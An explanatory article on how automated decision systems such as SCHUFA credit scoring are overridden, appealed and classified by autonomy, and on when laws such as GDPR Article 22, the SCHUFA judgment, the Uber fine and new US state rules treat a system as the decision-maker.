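# What an AI decision system decides, and how its outputs can be overridden or contested

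## Outputs, decisions and the people who can change them

An AI decision system is software whose output determines, or helps determine, what happens to a person. Banks use such systems on loan applications, employers on job applications, welfare offices on benefit claims, courts on bail, and online platforms on posts and accounts. The output may be a score, a label, a ranking, a recommendation or an instruction. It affects someone only after a rule or a member of staff turns it into a decision, and several people may be able to change the result before or after it takes effect.

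A bank's credit-scoring system shows the parts clearly and is among the oldest examples. The first scoring models date from the 1940s or earlier, according to *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the OCC, a US bank regulator.

### From application to refusal

When a person in Germany applies to a bank for a loan, the bank gets some of its data from the application form, which covers income, occupation and so on. The rest comes from a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of how people pay their bills. The bureau is often SCHUFA. The consumer federation vzbv notes in *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) that SCHUFA, by its own count, holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population.

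A scoring model then turns the data into a number. To build one, a modeller divides a sample of old accounts into those that went well and those that went badly, and looks for characteristics that separate the two groups. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of a US bank examiners' manual whose text dates from March 2007, describes a normal sample as at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have repaid, so the modeller has to make assumptions about them. Each possible answer, such as renting or owning a home, is then given a number of points, and an applicant's score is the total.

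A typical method, according to the German financial regulator BaFin, is logistic regression, which estimates the probability *p* of default from a weighted sum:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* is a fact about the applicant, and each *b* is a weight the modeller estimates from the old accounts. Because the terms are added together, the modeller can rescale the weights into points and flip the sign so that a high score means a low risk.

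SCHUFA introduced its current score on 17 March 2026, according to *The new SCHUFA score*, a customer guide from the bank BBVA. SCHUFA adds up points for twelve criteria to produce a score from 100 to 999. The table below shows three versions of one applicant's file. The points in its first three rows come from SCHUFA's pages on payment defaults, account inquiries and inquiries from outside banking. The 200 points for the other nine criteria and the threshold of 600 are invented.

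| | Clean file | Wrong entry: a default, just settled | Three account inquiries over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 264 | 100 | 264 |
| Inquiries for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 117 | 117 | 0 |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Other nine criteria | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| **Score** | **680** | **516** | **563** |
| **Result at a threshold of 600** | **Approve** | **Refuse** | **Refuse** |

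In the middle column, a company has reported somebody else's unpaid bill under the applicant's name. The entry lowers the applicant's score by 164 points, and the effect fades slowly. The applicant gets 135 points for this criterion a year after the debt is settled and 152 after two years. If the debt were still open, SCHUFA would not calculate a score. It would only tell the bank that a payment problem exists, and the bank would need a rule for applicants without a score.

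The bank chooses the threshold. The FDIC describes it as a balance that managers strike between approving more people and losing more money on bad loans. If they lower it from 600 to 550, the applicant at 563 gets the loan, although nothing about that applicant has changed. Some banks also have staff review applications that score within a set band. With a band from 550 to 650, a member of staff would review the applicant at 563, but the applicant at 516, whose file contains the actual mistake, would get an automatic refusal.

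SCHUFA maintains that the lender decides. Its score is merely a decision-making aid, SCHUFA writes, and banks add their own data and apply their own guidelines. This is fair as far as it goes, since a bank may well refuse someone with 900 points and no income. It is a poor description of what happens at 516. If the bank refuses everyone below 600, nobody there weighs the applicant's income or anything else, and the score has settled the matter. (European law has its own test for when a score counts as the decision.)

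### The reviewer and the affected person

The loan officer who opens the file is the reviewer, a member of staff who sees the output and may change what happens next. The applicant is the affected person, whom the decision is about. German applicants can now look up their new SCHUFA score, but they aren't using a system to decide something when they do.

Writers on AI often use "the user" for both the person who operates a system and the person it affects. The OECD (2022), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, separates the two in its framework for classifying AI systems. It defines users as people who use a system for a specific purpose, and "impacted stakeholders" as those the system affects, whether or not they ever interact with it. For credit scoring, it lists bank employees as the users, and consumers and the financial regulator as impacted stakeholders. It also classes the bank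 employee as an "amateur", its word for a user with no training, so the person best placed to question a score may know little about how it was produced.

The ambiguity of "users" matters most in promises. Suppose a software company advertises that users can override any score. The bank correctly takes "users" to mean its staff. An applicant who takes it to mean applicants will wrongly expect to be able to override their own score.

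### Who can change what

An override is a reviewer's choice of an outcome other than the one the system indicated. The score does not change. *Model Management Best Practices*, by the credit-scoring company FICO, distinguishes low-side overrides, which approve an applicant below the threshold, from high-side overrides, which decline one above it. An override can therefore hurt an applicant as well as help. According to the FDIC, overrides add information that the scoring system does not consider. A loan officer might learn that the applicant at 563 made those three inquiries while looking for an account without monthly fees, decide that this has little to do with repaying a loan, and approve the application. (vzbv heard from consumers who believed they had lost points in this way, by moving to cheaper providers.) The applicant can explain the inquiries but cannot override the outcome, and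 the loan officer can do so only as far as the bank allows.

Correction changes the data behind a score. The applicant who scored 516 can ask SCHUFA, or the company that reported the debt, to remove the false entry, and whoever keeps the record has to make the change. The score then returns to 680, but the refusal stands until the bank reviews the application again. Correction can't help the applicant who scored 563, because every entry in that file is true.

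Even a justified request can fail. vzbv examined complaints that German consumer advice centres received between March and May 2026. One consumer wrote to SCHUFA in early April asking for information and a correction, and had heard nothing by early May. Another wanted to correct the recorded age of a home address, but SCHUFA would accept only an official certificate that the consumer had to pay for. The advice centres pass on cases because they are striking, so these show what can go wrong but not how often.

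An appeal is the affected person's request for a review of a decision already made. The applicant starts the appeal and the bank decides it, at least at first. A successful appeal may lead to an override or a correction. Contesting a decision is broader and means challenging it on stated grounds, by appeal, complaint or lawsuit.

Under Article 18(8) of the European Union's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, loan applicants whose credit check involves automated processing of personal data may obtain a clear explanation, put forward their point of view, and request a review. The review covers both the assessment and its outcome, as Guillem Izquierdo notes in *Los derechos del consumidor*, but the lender may still refuse the loan afterward. Germany's new credit law is due to take effect on 20 November 2026, according to Verbraucherzentrale NRW's guide for borrowers, *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November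 2026*.

An applicant who appeals also needs to know which score the bank used. SCHUFA has reported that only around 25 percent of the companies that used its older industry scores had moved to the new score, and that it expected about half of all customers to be using the new score by the end of 2026. If a bank has not moved, the applicant may look up a different score from the one it used.

Opting out means avoiding the system's influence, either by asking for a decision made without it or by going to a lender that does not use it. The applicant can do this only where lenders offer an alternative. Later reversal means changing a decision after it has taken effect. The bank can do this and a court may be able to order it, but the applicant can only ask for it. A reversal may also come too late, for example if a loan is approved in June but another buyer took the flat in April.

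### The OECD's four modes of optionality

The OECD's framework groups these powers under "optionality", which is how much choice people have about whether a system's effects reach them. It lists four modes: users cannot opt out of the output, can opt out of it, can challenge or correct it, or can reverse it afterwards. All four refer to "users", although the OECD's definition of optionality also covers impacted stakeholders. For a bank loan, the mode that applies depends on which of these groups one means.

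| Mode | Loan officer | Applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot opt out | True where bank policy requires a score on every file | True in practice for most ordinary loans |
| Can opt out | Only if the bank allows decisions without a score | Only by finding a lender that does not score, or going without |
| Can challenge or correct | Can override within limits that the bank sets; cannot rewrite the bureau's record | Can request a correction and, in the EU, a review; other people decide both |
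| Can reverse afterwards | Sometimes, with authority to reopen the file | No; the bank can, and sometimes a court |

The OECD classifies credit scoring as "Not optional / cannot opt out". That is right about the applicant, but it is hard to reconcile with the role of the bank employee, whom the OECD names as the user. The same classification gives the system low autonomy, meaning that it acts only if a person agrees, and that person can refuse. In an OECD survey testing the framework, 26 people classified the credit-scoring system in full, and more than three-quarters of them gave the same answer on optionality, but the result does not show whether they were thinking of the applicant or the employee.

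The classification is also incomplete. The OECD's questionnaire has separate questions on whether users can opt out and whether they can challenge or correct the output, but the entry for credit scoring covers only opting out. More than one mode can apply at once. An applicant in the EU cannot easily avoid scoring and cannot reverse a refusal on their own, but can demand a review. Somebody who read only "cannot opt out" would wrongly conclude that a refused applicant has no remedy.

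### Automation bias

Overrides and appeals both depend on a person reviewing the case, and that reviewer has usually already seen the output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, a loan officer might refuse the applicant with a score of 516 even though the address on the disputed debt does not match the one on the application. Automation bias also includes missing a problem because the system raised no warning.

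Officers can develop this bias without being lazy. An officer with forty files to clear sees the score first, interprets the rest of the file in light of it, and may have to write a justification only when disagreeing. After the score has been right many times, checking it starts to feel like wasted effort. The bias is hard to see from outside because agreement alone doesn't prove it; an officer may have examined the file and found the output correct. If a bank's reviewers change one output in a hundred, the model may be excellent or the reviewers may have stopped checking.

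### Four views of the right safeguard

People who accept these distinctions still disagree about which power to rely on. Some want a competent reviewer with real authority to override the system to check its output before it affects anyone, because a person can consider facts that the system leaves out. Others argue that a well-tested model, applied consistently, usually does better than case-by-case judgment, so staff should override it rarely and record their reasons. Critics of human review think a reviewer often just makes a bad system look acceptable, and they would require the institution to justify the system before using it and answer for the harm it does. Still others would give the affected person a right to contest the decision, under which the person is told the reasons for it and must receive a response.

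This disagreement is partly about fairness and who should be blamed for a mistake. Much of the rest depends on questions that evidence can help answer: whether reviewers notice wrong outputs, whether their overrides improve decisions, whether appeals reach the people a system has wronged and repair the damage, and whether a better-designed review would change any of those results.

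## How assessors establish what a system decides

An assessor may be a regulator, an outside auditor or an employee of the organisation that uses the system. The assessor has to work out which results the system decides by itself before anyone can judge whether reviewers or appeals correct its mistakes. The vendor's brochure is little help, because two banks can buy the same credit-scoring software and one may refuse applicants automatically while the other passes every score to a loan officer.

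### Seven tasks

The OECD's classification framework covers what a system decides under "Task and Output", one of its five dimensions. A system's task is the function it performs, and the OECD lists seven tasks. The table gives an example of each from decisions about people.

| Task | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Sorts images, sound or text into categories | Matching a traveller's face to a passport photo |
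| Event detection | Finds patterns and outliers | Flagging an unusual card payment |
| Forecasting | Predicts outcomes from past behaviour | Estimating whether a borrower will default |
| Personalisation | Builds a profile of one person and adapts to it | Ranking job adverts for a jobseeker |
| Interaction support | Interprets and produces content in a conversation | Answering questions about a benefit |
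| Goal-driven optimisation | Searches for the best way to reach a set goal | Choosing which homes get a limited number of inspections |
| Reasoning with knowledge structures | Infers new outcomes through modelling and simulation | Applying coded benefit rules to a claim |

Many systems combine several tasks, or join a task to an action. The OECD calls these composite systems and gives examples such as a fraud detector that spots a suspicious pattern and then freezes the bank account. It warns that nobody can plan and test a network of linked systems the way a single developer can plan and test a hybrid system. In lending, an assessor who looks only at the credit score may miss a separate fraud check that rejects some applications before any officer opens them.

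It can also be unclear where a system ends. Early test notes from the OECD (2021) describe finding the boundary between a system and its context as an open problem. For example, a software vendor can fairly call a bank's score threshold the bank's responsibility, but an assessor who leaves it out will have trouble explaining who refused the applicant with 516 points.

### Four levels of autonomy

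An assessor can know a system's task without knowing who acts on the result. The OECD has a separate scale for this, the autonomy level, which describes how far a system can act without a person. The right-hand column shows the approximate equivalent of each level on an older ten-step scale.

| OECD level | Rule | How a loan refusal would work | Older scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The system cannot act; a person uses or ignores the output | The officer sees a score and writes the refusal | 2–4 |
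| Low ("human in the loop") | The system acts if a person agrees | The refusal goes out when the officer confirms it | 5 |
| Medium ("human on the loop") | The system acts unless a person vetoes | The refusal goes out at 5 p.m. unless the officer stops it | 6 |
| High ("human out of the loop") | The system acts without a person | The refusal goes out at once | 7–10 |

The OECD credits its levels to the engineer Mica Endsley's 1987 work in aviation, but the idea is older. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles, described ten ways for an operator and a computer to share control. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published the best-known version in 2000. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion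 if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object. From level 7 upward it acts first, and the levels differ in how much the person hears afterwards. VentureBeat's *We keep talking about AI agents* offers this scale as a more detailed alternative to the six levels for self-driving cars.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also split the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This is an improvement for anyone assessing a credit-scoring system. The software may collect the data and calculate the score with no human help, then wait for an officer before anything happens. An assessor could reasonably call its autonomy high or low, depending on whether they were thinking of the calculation or the refusal letter.

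### Why people agree on the task but not on autonomy

The OECD tested its framework on the public through an online survey, which received more than 850 responses in June 2021. Of these, 151 gave a complete classification of one of seven named systems, such as a voice assistant or a program that finds icebergs in satellite images. Average consistency, meaning how far people gave the same answer, was 78 percent on the system's task, but only 56 percent on its autonomy and 58 percent on the degree of human involvement.

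The OECD lists seven possible answers for the task and three for each of the other two questions, so guesswork alone should have produced more agreement on autonomy than on the task. But the 78 percent agreement on the task may be too high. A system can have several tasks, and for criteria made up of several questions the OECD averaged the agreement on each answer. If it did that here, everyone who left "personalisation" unticked for the iceberg finder counted as agreeing. The size of the gap is therefore doubtful.

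The 26 people who classified credit scoring mostly agreed on its task, but no more than half chose the same autonomy level. The OECD's own ratings also differ. Its framework report rates credit scoring as low autonomy, with a human in the loop, which means an officer must consent to a refusal. The launch slides from the same month, OECD's *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022), rate it as medium, with a human on the loop, which means a refusal goes out unless an officer stops it.

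A larger experiment found the same weakness. Aiken (2021), in *Classifying AI Systems*, asked 361 people in the United States to classify systems from short written descriptions, using one of four frameworks, and collected 1,831 classifications. With the best of the simpler frameworks, people matched the experts' answer on a system's impact 73 percent of the time and on its autonomy 48 percent of the time. That framework replaced "high", "medium" and "low" with "action", "decision" and "perception", which name the last thing the system does before a person takes over. The labels helped somewhat, but only two of the eight systems reached Aiken's threshold for consistency on autonomy, which was 65 percent of people choosing the same level. Under another framework, 76 percent of people chose "medium" for a program that predicts drug interactions, while the experts had chosen "low". The experts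 also disagreed among themselves, so their answers are an unreliable standard of accuracy.

Autonomy is harder to classify because it depends mostly on facts about the organisation using the system. The description "predicts whether borrowers will repay" is enough to identify forecasting, but it omits the score threshold, the loan officer's authority, and what happens to files that nobody opens. The level of autonomy may also vary between applicants. If a bank reviews only scores between 550 and 650, the software has high autonomy over an applicant who scores 516 and low autonomy over one who scores 563.

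A system may behave more or less autonomously than its designers specified, and observers have no way of measuring its autonomy in use, according to *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024). Office routine can also change how autonomous a system is in practice. If a loan officer confirms every refusal without opening the file, a system specified as having low autonomy works much like one with high autonomy, even though its code is unchanged.

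### Canada's questionnaire

Canada makes federal departments answer such questions before they launch a system. The 28 May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. A department fills it in at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publishes the final results.

To explain the system's role, a department describes what the system can do, who built it, who is accountable for it and which administrative decision it makes or supports. The Secretariat advises teams to find out beforehand how the system will assist or replace an official's judgment. Another 20 questions cover impact, including how long the decision's effects last and whether they are reversible. (The OECD had noticed in its test notes that its own framework lacked a question on reversibility.) Questions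 about recourse come under mitigation, where the department describes its audit trails, the reasons the system produces and the process for challenging a decision.

Each answer earns points, and the total puts the project at one of four impact levels. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points and the mitigation questions up to 77. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points gets 15 percent off its risk score. For example, a benefits system with 90 risk points has 53 percent of the maximum, which makes it Level III, "high impact". If the department earns 62 mitigation points, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45 percent of the maximum, and the system drops to Level II.

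The drop could change who decides, because the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the questionnaire supports, allows a system at Level I or II to make decisions without direct human involvement. At Level III or IV, the process must include specific points for human intervention, and a person must make the final decision. Level III also requires approval from the department's top official, and Level IV from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Level I requires no peer review, Levels II and III require at least one outside expert or a published specification, and Level IV normally requires at least two experts. So in a borderline case, a department with good consultation, data checks and privacy measures could avoid having a person make the final decision. This treats the human decision as something other safeguards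 can replace, though one can defend it as a reward for careful work.

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Higher impact levels still require more human involvement and more rigorous peer review. At every level, departments must give people whatever options exist for challenging the decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive also covers systems that only assist the officer who makes the final decision, so a department cannot avoid the directive by having an officer sign at the end.

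In the scoring, the question on the decision itself carries at most 8 of the 169 risk points, while the questions on data carry up to 55. A team that does not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the team gets no credit for what it doesn't know, but on risk questions it means that a team that hasn't found out what its system does may end up at a lower impact level than a team that has.

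### Tracing decisions through a bank

Answers to a questionnaire are only as reliable as the investigation behind them. To investigate, an assessor can list the system's outputs, find the thresholds, find out what happens if nobody acts and who may change the result, and then compare the logs with the written procedure.

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications in a month. Its system approves applicants who score above 650 and refuses those who score below 550. It refers everyone in between to a loan officer, recommending approval for scores of 600 or more and refusal for lower ones. The numbers are invented, but the arrangement is ordinary.

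| Route | Applications | If nobody acts | Who can change the result before it takes effect | Result differs from the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 600 | The loan goes ahead | Nobody | 0 |
| Automatic refusal | 250 | The refusal goes out | Nobody | 0 |
| Referral | 150 | The file waits | Loan officer | 9 |

The score is the most obvious output, but the system also produces a label (approve, refuse or refer) and, for referred files, a recommendation. It may also suggest an interest rate or a credit limit. A list of refusals would miss applicants whose complaint is that they got a loan on bad terms. The assessor should also include the order in which files appear on the officer's screen as an output, because it affects who gets a loan in time if officers never reach the bottom of the queue.

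The system has three thresholds, at 550, 600 and 650. The assessor should check them in the running software's settings as well as in the policy manual, because a manager may have changed one without updating the manual.

To find out what happens if nobody acts, the assessor can submit test applications and leave them alone. At this bank, 850 out of 1,000 applications get a result with no person involved, which the OECD would call high autonomy. The other 150 wait for an officer, which is low autonomy. If the recommendation took effect automatically after two days, those 150 would have medium autonomy. The OECD report labels credit scoring "low autonomy", which would fit only 15 percent of this bank's applications.

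Job titles don't reliably show who may change the result. An officer may have authority only up to a certain loan amount, or may need a supervisor's signature to depart from the recommendation but not to follow it. Bank staff can reverse the 850 automatic results only after the applicant has been told.

Finally, the assessor compares all this with the logs. Suppose the bank has written in its procedure that "an officer reviews every refusal". The log has no officer's name against 250 of the refusals, so that statement is false. Time stamps can also show whether an officer opened a file before it closed. Suppose the recommendation did take effect after two days, and the log showed that 40 of the 150 referred files had closed at the deadline without an officer opening them. The system would then have decided 890 applications by itself, and the officers' 9 changes would have come from the other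 110 referred files.

The 9 changes should also be measured against the 150 files that officers could change, which gives a rate of 6 percent. As a share of all applications, the rate is 0.9 percent. A bank could quote the lower figure to show how rarely its staff find fault with the system. That figure is accurate but misleading, because officers had no chance to disagree about the other 850 applications.

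In the other 141 referred files, the officer did what the system recommended. Assessors cannot tell from agreement alone whether the officers checked, or from the log what they would have decided if the system had recommended something else.

### Measuring influence by experiment

The direct way to establish what a system decides is to change its output and see whether the decision changes. In real cases this raises an ethical problem, because the researcher would have to show officers a falsely low score for someone applying for a loan or a university place. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, avoided this problem at a highly selective American university.

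The university's admissions officers already saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on the applicant's predicted chance of admission. Lee and colleagues built two models to produce that score. Both used the same method and the same kinds of information, but one learned from one past year of applications and the other from two. They were similarly accurate on early applicants from the 2021–22 cycle, ranking a randomly chosen admitted applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one about 81 and 82 percent of the time. But the two models gave different scores to 73.2 percent of the 19,545 applicants in the experiment, and the average gap across all applicants was about one and a half points.

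For each applicant, the researchers picked at random which model's score the officers would see. The officers did not know which model it came from. Neither model was known to be worse, so nobody received a score that the researchers believed to be wrong. But whenever the models disagreed, chance determined whether officers saw the more favourable number. Lee and colleagues call the effect of this "algorithmic sensitivity":

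AS = E[*Y*(*H*) − *Y*(*L*) | the two scores differ]

*H* is the higher of the applicant's two scores and *L* is the lower. *Y* is 1 if the university admits the applicant and 0 if it does not, and E is the average over applicants. AS would be large if officers followed the score they were shown, and zero if that score made no difference. Nobody can observe the same applicant under both scores, but because the score shown was chosen at random, the two groups should be alike in everything else, and the difference in their admission rates estimates AS.

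The models disagreed about 14,305 applicants. Officers admitted about 4.4 percent of them when they saw the higher score and 4.0 percent when they saw the lower one. The estimated effect was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so it was not statistically distinguishable from zero (*p* = 0.21). Bigger gaps between the scores did not produce bigger effects. Among groups with gaps of three to five points, the higher score seemed to help some and hurt others, which looks like noise.

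This is good evidence that officers were not mechanically following the score, but weaker evidence that the score had no influence. The data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point, but when the admission rate is 4 percent, one point would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter. Lee and colleagues also point out that officers may have given the score little weight, or may have relied on it while ignoring modest differences. Because every officer saw some score, the experiment could not test what would have happened without one.

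The admissions figures also show how badly ordinary records can mislead. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, but the models had learned to predict the university's own past decisions, so high-scoring applicants would have done well even if no officer had looked at the score. Lee and colleagues therefore seem too quick to take the rise as a sign that the scores were "consequential inputs". An assessor with only the logs would have seen decisions that closely tracked the score and might well have concluded that the system was deciding whom to admit.

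The result does not carry over to the bank. The university used no thresholds and presented the score as a rough guide to what officers should focus on. The bank's system decides 850 applications by threshold, and the assessor needs no experiment for these because a score on the other side of the threshold changes the decision by design. An experiment with two equally accurate scoring models would be worth running on the 150 referred files, but it would take a long time. Even if the models gave opposite recommendations on every file, and officers approved about half, one month's files would give a margin of error of 16 percentage points either way. After a year, with 1,800 files, the margin would still be almost 5 points.

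## When the law treats the system as the decision-maker

Laws on automated decisions apply only when the system played a large enough part in the decision, and legislatures disagree about how large that part must be. Some base the test on whether a person took part in the decision, and others on how much the system's output mattered. A bank may therefore agree with an assessor about everything its software does and still deny that any of these laws applies.

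One refusal is enough to compare these laws. The applicant with 563 points falls in the bank's referral band, and the system recommends refusal. A loan officer looks at the file for two minutes and confirms. The applicant with 516 points gets a refusal that no officer has seen, which is an easier case under almost every law.

### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right therefore applies only when there is a decision, no person had a real part in making it, and the consequences are serious. A legal effect is a change in someone's rights, such as the loss of a benefit. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but the GDPR's preamble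 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, which is almost exactly the situation of the applicant with 516 points.

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces this idea to France's data protection law of 6 January 1978. Article 2 of the law's original text barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour even partly on an automated profile. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile, but not as their only basis. The EU's 1995 data protection directive made this second, weaker rule a right for people in every member state, and the GDPR has continued that right since May 2018.

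Under guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2017, a decision is still "solely" automated if staff routinely apply the system's output without any actual influence on the result. A bank therefore can't avoid the rule by paying someone to click "confirm" on every refusal. Human involvement has to be meaningful, which means the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

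Whether Article 22 covers the bank's refusal at 563 therefore depends on what the officer did in those two minutes. The bank has a good argument that a person decided if the officer read the application and could have approved it, but not if the officer looked only at the score. The guidelines set no minimum time, and a log entry of two minutes is consistent with either case.

### How a score became a decision

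The rule has a second weakness when one company calculates the score and another, such as a bank, acts on it. The scoring company can say it decides nothing, while the bank can say its loan officer made the decision. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, addressed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment.

A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the weights as a trade secret and said its customers made the actual decisions. She complained to the data protection authority in Hesse in October 2018, lost in June 2020 and appealed. The administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating the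 score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU (2023) said yes, finding that all three conditions were met. The GDPR does not define "decision", but according to its preamble a decision may include "a measure", and the judges thought this broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The second condition was met because SCHUFA's scoring is profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person, and the Wiesbaden court had assumed in its question that the scoring was automated. On the third, the judges held that the score significantly affects the applicant, relying on the Wiesbaden court's finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases".

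They also worried that applicants might be unable to get an explanation of their score. If the score were only preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic, because it would have decided nothing. The bank would have to explain it but generally could not, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

This is a convincing reason to hold SCHUFA responsible, but it somewhat stretches the meaning of "decision". Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, observed that the requirement of a decision was less clearly met than the other conditions, and that the judges settled the point by relying on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. The judgment therefore makes a credit score a decision only when lenders use it in a certain way, which SCHUFA does not control and an applicant cannot see.

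The judges did not define "strongly", and whether a bank draws strongly on a score can depend on which files one counts. Suppose the bank applies its thresholds directly to the SCHUFA score, and that 75 of its 150 referred files came with a recommendation to refuse. Adding the 250 automatic refusals gives 325 applicants who scored below 600. Even if all nine of the officers' changes were approvals among the 75, the bank refused 316 of the 325, or 97 percent, which seems to fit "almost all cases". Among the 75 whose files an officer saw, it refused 66, or 88 percent, a figure more favorable to SCHUFA.

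### The fine on Uber

The largest penalty so far under Article 22 came in a more clear-cut case. On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts without any person taking part, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about this. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and went to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there.

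Suspected fraud led to a temporary deactivation of a driver's Uber account, and low customer ratings could lead to a temporary or permanent one, as the French regulator CNIL explains in *Automated decisions* (2026). Temporary deactivations also fell under Article 22, because drivers cannot earn anything through Uber while their accounts are blocked. This matters outside the taxi trade because a block may fall under Article 22 even if the organisation can lift it a week later.

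Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling) reports Uber's response that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. Uber denies ever having automated permanent deactivations, but *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports the company as saying that it "no longer" does so, which is a different claim. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That number is relevant to the size of the fine, but it covers only one year, excludes drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud, and doesn't show that a person was involved.

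If the authority has its facts right, the case was simple and gives little guidance on how much human review would have been enough. That was the issue when the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on other Uber drivers in April 2023. Uber argued that staff had looked at the fraud cases before it dismissed the drivers, but the court thought the staff's role was little more than symbolic and treated the dismissals as automated.

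### The same refusal under other laws

The table shows the bank in different jurisdictions. The American federal test applies only to government agencies, so the lender in that row is an agency.

| Law | What brings a case under it | Status in early December 2026 | Officer confirms refusal at 563 | Nobody reviews refusal at 516 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22(1) | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | In force since 2018 | Covered if the review was a token; SCHUFA's score may count separately | Covered |
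| UK: Article 22A | No meaningful human involvement in a significant decision | In force since 5 February 2026 | Covered if the review was not meaningful | Covered |
| California: privacy regulations | Output replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Duties start 1 January 2027 | Not covered if the officer meets a three-part test | Meets the test, but an exemption for financial data probably applies |
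| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Output "materially influences" the decision | Starts 1 January 2027; rules in draft at the October hearing | Presumed covered; the bank can rebut this | Covered |
| US federal agencies: 2025 memorandum | Output is "a principal basis" for the decision | Agencies had until April 2026 to comply | Probably covered | Covered |
| EU: AI Act, Article 6(3) | A listed use, unless an exemption applies | Main duties postponed to December 2027 | Covered | Covered |

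Britain kept most of the European test when it replaced its version of Article 22. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so the idea from the regulators' guidelines is now in the statute. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must also consider how far profiling produced the decision. That helps the applicant with 563 points, since a credit score is profiling. The larger change is that the law now usually allows organisations to make solely automated decisions, with safeguards. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but do not have to follow it.

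California's test depends more directly on what the reviewer did. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a business "substantially replaces" human decision-making when it uses an output to make a significant decision without human involvement. For the involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The refusal at 563 would therefore fall outside the regulations if a careful officer reviewed it, even if the score was the main reason for it, but not if the officer never opened the file. Both applicants also face a further obstacle, because although the regulations list lending among the decisions they cover, the privacy statute behind them exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law already governs. Most bank loan applications probably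 fall under that exemption, however the bank decides them.

The federal test appears in a memorandum that the White House budget office sent to government agencies in April 2025. AI is "high-impact" if its output serves as a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The output need only be "a" principal basis, and a decision can have several, so an agency could not avoid the label just by showing that its officer also looked at the applicant's income. With a score of 563, though, the agency could argue that the officer gave it little weight, and the memorandum leaves the initial judgment to the agency.

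Article 6 of the EU's AI Act differs again because it classifies the software before anyone applies for a loan. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, which brings duties such as human oversight under Article 14. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This can apply if, for example, the system performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for an assessment. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Credit scoring is profiling, so the bank's system is covered whether an applicant scores 516 or 563, and also when it approves the applicant. A program that only sorts uploaded payslips into folders could well be exempt.

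### Colorado's attempt to define influence

Colorado has gone furthest in trying to define influence. The state passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 but never put it into effect. President Trump criticized the law in an executive order in December 2025, and in April 2026 a large AI developer, supported by the US Justice Department, sued to have it declared unconstitutional (Holland & Knight, 2026). Colorado replaced the law in May 2026.

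The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about loans, jobs, housing, insurance and several other matters. An output must be more than a "de minimis", or negligible, factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The law excludes incidental and clerical uses, as well as tools used solely to summarise, organise or route information for human review.

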